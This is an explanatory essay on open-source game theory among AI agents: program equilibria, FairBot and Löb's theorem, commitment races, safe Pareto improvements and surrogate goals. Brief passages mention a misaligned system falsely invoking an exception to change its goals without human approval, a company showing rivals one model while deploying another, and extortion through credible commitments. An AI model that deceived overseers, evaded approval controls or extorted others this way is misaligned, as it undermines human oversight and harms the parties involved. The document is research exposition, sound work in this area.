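In the cases so far, only one side has been predictable. If both agents are programs and each can read the other's code before acting, the prisoner's dilemma changes even when they play it only once. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced games in which each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and returns a move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different one.

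*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes Tennenholtz's example, in which each player submits a program to play the prisoner's dilemma and the programs can read each other's code. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With the usual payoffs, two players who both submit it get 3 each. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program defects, so neither gains by switching.

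This is an unusually pure form of deterrence, because each program contains a punishment that never runs, and each player can know about it without having suffered it. The threat is credible because the program will carry it out whether or not the player would still want that. But players don't have to choose such programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every equilibrium of the ordinary game survives, because players can submit programs that ignore their input. Two programs that always defect are therefore also in equilibrium.

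Exact matching is fragile because an extra space or a renamed variable makes two programs count as different. Two companies that independently wrote the same cooperative rule would therefore both defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

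Two FairBots with enough time to search for proofs will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, even if their code differs. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate in turn, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot cooperates when it finds that proof.

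Simulation is another way to avoid exact matching. In a version Oesterheld published in 2019, the program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 1/ε steps on average, always in cooperation. A program that always defects earns 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε against this one. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.2, much less than the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

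Such programs can also support unequal outcomes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* explains that a folk theorem holds for program games, so conditional programs can sustain in a single round the range of outcomes that would otherwise require repeated play. Players who want to cooperate may still submit programs that support different splits of the gains, and each program may then treat the other as a defector.

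### Language models as readers of code

Proving properties of an opponent is slow, and usually impossible when the opponent is a large neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* instead uses language models as approximate interpreters, so an agent can respond to an opponent's policy written as code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* studies language models in games where programs act for the players, including the standard prisoner's dilemma.

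An agent that can only approximately read another program's code will make mistakes, but we can calculate how accurate it must be for cooperating with it to earn more than defecting. Suppose the agent cooperates when it judges that the other program will cooperate, and its judgment is right with probability a. Against this agent, a program that always cooperates earns an average of 3a, while one that always defects earns 5(1 − a) + a = 5 − 4a. Cooperating therefore earns more if a is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. That accuracy seems achievable for short, honest code, but an opponent that intends to defect has a reason to write misleading code, so accuracy on ordinary programs would overstate how well the arrangement works.

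Readable code also makes deterrence easy to test. An experimenter could show a model one of two opposing programs and tell it that the program will receive its reply as input. The first program cooperates if the model does and defects otherwise, while the second always cooperates. Both give a cooperating model a payoff of 3, and they differ only in how they respond to defection. A payoff-maximising model should cooperate with the first and defect against the second, where defecting earns 5. If a model cooperates with both, the threat of punishment isn't why it cooperates. Comments and variable names would have to be neutral, so that the model can't respond to a word such as "retaliate" without following the logic.

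Reading another agent's code helps little if that code doesn't control what the agent does. Clifton gives the example of two robots that each make their move by pressing a button. Each may have read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the program controls the other robot's finger. A company could also show its rivals one model and deploy another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, discuss ways to check which program is in control, including cryptographic proofs that a particular computation took place. They add that mutual transparency between programs has yet to find practical applications.

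### When both sides bind themselves

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and the programs let them reach it. In the game of chicken, each player wants the other to give way. In Clifton's version, each player gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, they crash and get −10 each.

In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel first wins, because the other driver's best response is then to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash. Clifton uses Daniel Kokotajlo's term "commitment race" for a situation in which AI systems, or the people in charge of them, hurry to bind themselves to improve their bargaining position.

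A 2026 research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk describes how two AI systems dividing a resource could commit to incompatible demands. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent, but the other needs time to verify that it has done so. Both may therefore lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done.

Suppose two agents are dividing a resource. If both wait, each gets 50. If only one locks in a demand for 60, the other sees it and accepts 40. If both lock in, they fight and destroy the whole resource. When the other agent locks in with probability p, locking in earns 60(1 − p) on average and waiting earns 40p + 50(1 − p), which are equal at p = 0.2. If both agents independently lock in with that probability, they fight 4 percent of the time. Agents that underestimate how likely the other is to lock in would fight more often. For example, if each estimates p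 at 0.1, locking in appears to earn 5 more than waiting, so both lock in and the resource is lost.

An agent may not want to promise to withdraw its demand if the other turns out to have made an incompatible one. Such promises might make conflict less likely, but the Center explains that an agent known to withdraw invites others to make high demands. Clifton notes that close monitoring also has a drawback. It can reveal one side's commitment in time for the other to avoid making its own, but it also gives each side more reason to commit first, since a commitment is of little use if the other side can't see it.

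Clifton suggests more careful commitments, where an agent threatens to fight only if the other rejects a particular split that both would prefer to the original contest. If both agents propose the same split, they avoid conflict. If they use different standards of fairness, or estimate the payoffs slightly differently, their proposals don't match and they can still end up in conflict.

### Keeping the demands and reducing the damage

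A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever strategies they would have used originally. It doesn't require them to agree on a fair split. One example is a surrogate goal, which redirects a threat toward something harmless.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) asks whether it would be better for Alice and Bob to play chicken or to get $5 each. The answer depends on which equilibrium of chicken they would reach, and often nobody knows. For some pairs of games, though, one can prove that the first will have a better outcome than the second without knowing how the players choose between equilibria. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states one assumption that makes this possible, that agents play two games with the same structure in corresponding ways.

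Making conflict less harmful is not enough, because players may then risk it more often. In one equilibrium of Clifton's game of chicken, each player goes straight 10 percent of the time when the loss from a crash is 10. If the loss is 2 instead, and the players know it, each goes straight 50 percent of the time in the corresponding equilibrium.

| | Each player goes straight | Both crash | Average payoff to each |
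|---|---|---|---|
| A crash costs 10 | 10% | 1% | −0.10 |
| A crash costs 2 and the players adjust | 50% | 25% | −0.50 |
| A crash costs 2 but they play as if it cost 10 | 10% | 1% | −0.02 |

The milder crash makes both players worse off, because they take so many more risks. Both gain only if they keep playing as cautiously as before. The Center similarly describes safe Pareto improvements as reducing the harm from conflict while committing to bargain as if the harm were unchanged.

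In a simulated conflict, two countries let a trusted simulator decide who would win a war instead of fighting it. Clifton takes an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, the stronger would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would cost each of them 25. If they fight, the stronger country gets 70 − 25 = 45 on average and the weaker gets 30 − 25 = 5. If they use the simulator, they get 70 and 30 on average. The loser of the simulation would gain by starting a real war, so this works only if both countries can bind themselves to accept the result. They also have to agree on the odds, which is difficult when each has secrets about its own strength.

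The stronger country may still object to simulating the war. If a real war would inflict losses of 40 on each country, the weaker one would win 30 on average and end up with −10, so it would surrender and leave the stronger country with all 100. If the war can be simulated without those losses, the weaker country prefers to fight, and the stronger country's average share drops to 70. To protect the stronger country, the weaker one must commit to surrender whenever it would have surrendered to avoid a real war. The simulation then replaces only wars that would otherwise have happened.

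### Would agents accept such an arrangement?

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to programs. A renegotiation program first makes the same demands it would have made without renegotiation. If those demands lead to conflict and the other side also has a renegotiation program, both programs propose a less damaging outcome, which takes effect if their proposals match.

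The Center illustrates this with two agents negotiating over the values of a successor system. One demands half the influence. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If they use renegotiation programs instead, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but both then propose to fight for control without the device. The outcome may still be terrible, but it is better for both than the device going off.

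Each agent also has to want to take part. It may worry that the other will demand more if conflict would do less harm, as in the game of chicken with the milder crash. The two may also prefer different improvements. In the territorial dispute where war costs 25, a coin toss would give each country 50 on average, which is also better than fighting. The weaker country would prefer the coin toss and the stronger would prefer the simulator, so they could fail to agree on either.

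DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which agents prefer to use the same improvement, which leaves no agent worse off than if it had conceded everything. According to the Center, their proof assumes that the agents commit independently and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. It also restricts what an agent can believe about agents that refuse to take part. The second assumption is hard to satisfy because an agent has to establish what its rival would have demanded without the arrangement, and the situation that would have revealed this demand does not occur once the arrangement is in place.

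The Center's agenda therefore raises the question of which demands are acceptable. Under one candidate standard, an agent must demand the same amount it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part. A stricter standard requires the amount it would have demanded if it had known about that refusal in advance. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not its rival takes part meets the first standard. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it expected a refusal, because the hope of less damaging conflict has already raised its demand.

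The Center expects capable systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its goals without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but it would prevent a system that could no longer reach any humans during a war from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for that case. The safety of this exception is hard to judge, because a system with bad goals could have reasons to claim that it applied.

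The agenda includes plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, misunderstand what a safe Pareto improvement is, or are too confident about unsettled questions. Based on informal evidence so far, the Center's researchers say that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material. They also warn that training models to avoid bad commitments could make them put off useful ones.

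### Who gains from the power to commit?

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". It can help when all parties would gain from an agreement but don't trust each other to keep it. For instance, an AI system could bind itself to erase confidential information after using it, which no person can reliably do. They also mention the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power helped cause the First World War. If Russia could have bound itself not to expand its influence, there might have been less reason to fight.

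The same ability makes extortion work better. Victims of ransomware are more likely to pay if the attacker can guarantee to restore their data. Whoever commits first also has an advantage, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one player publishes a program that defects with probability r against a program that always cooperates, and defects every time against anything else. A second player who reads this program gets 3(1 − r) by always cooperating and 1 by refusing, so they cooperate as long as r is below 2/3. The first player then gets 3 + 2r, which can be almost 4.33. Press and Dyson's extortion policies approach the same limit over many rounds, but here one round is enough. If both players publish such programs before reading the other's, both programs defect and the players get 1 each.

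I think the case for commitment is strongest when agents can read one another's conditions before they bind themselves, and can cancel a commitment by mutual consent. Neither is likely to happen automatically, because an agent that hopes to move first gains by binding itself early and irrevocably. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting which commitments AI systems may make and relying more on reputation. An agent can also use its reputation to threaten others, but to earn that reputation it has to carry out some of its threats, even when doing so leaves it worse off.

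They also recommend keeping people involved in decisions with very high stakes, although a threat can be more believable when nobody can stop it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it would have left little chance to call off the attack. But having a person in charge doesn't guarantee a better decision. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated American missile-defence system targeted a British plane. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system, and both people on board the plane died.
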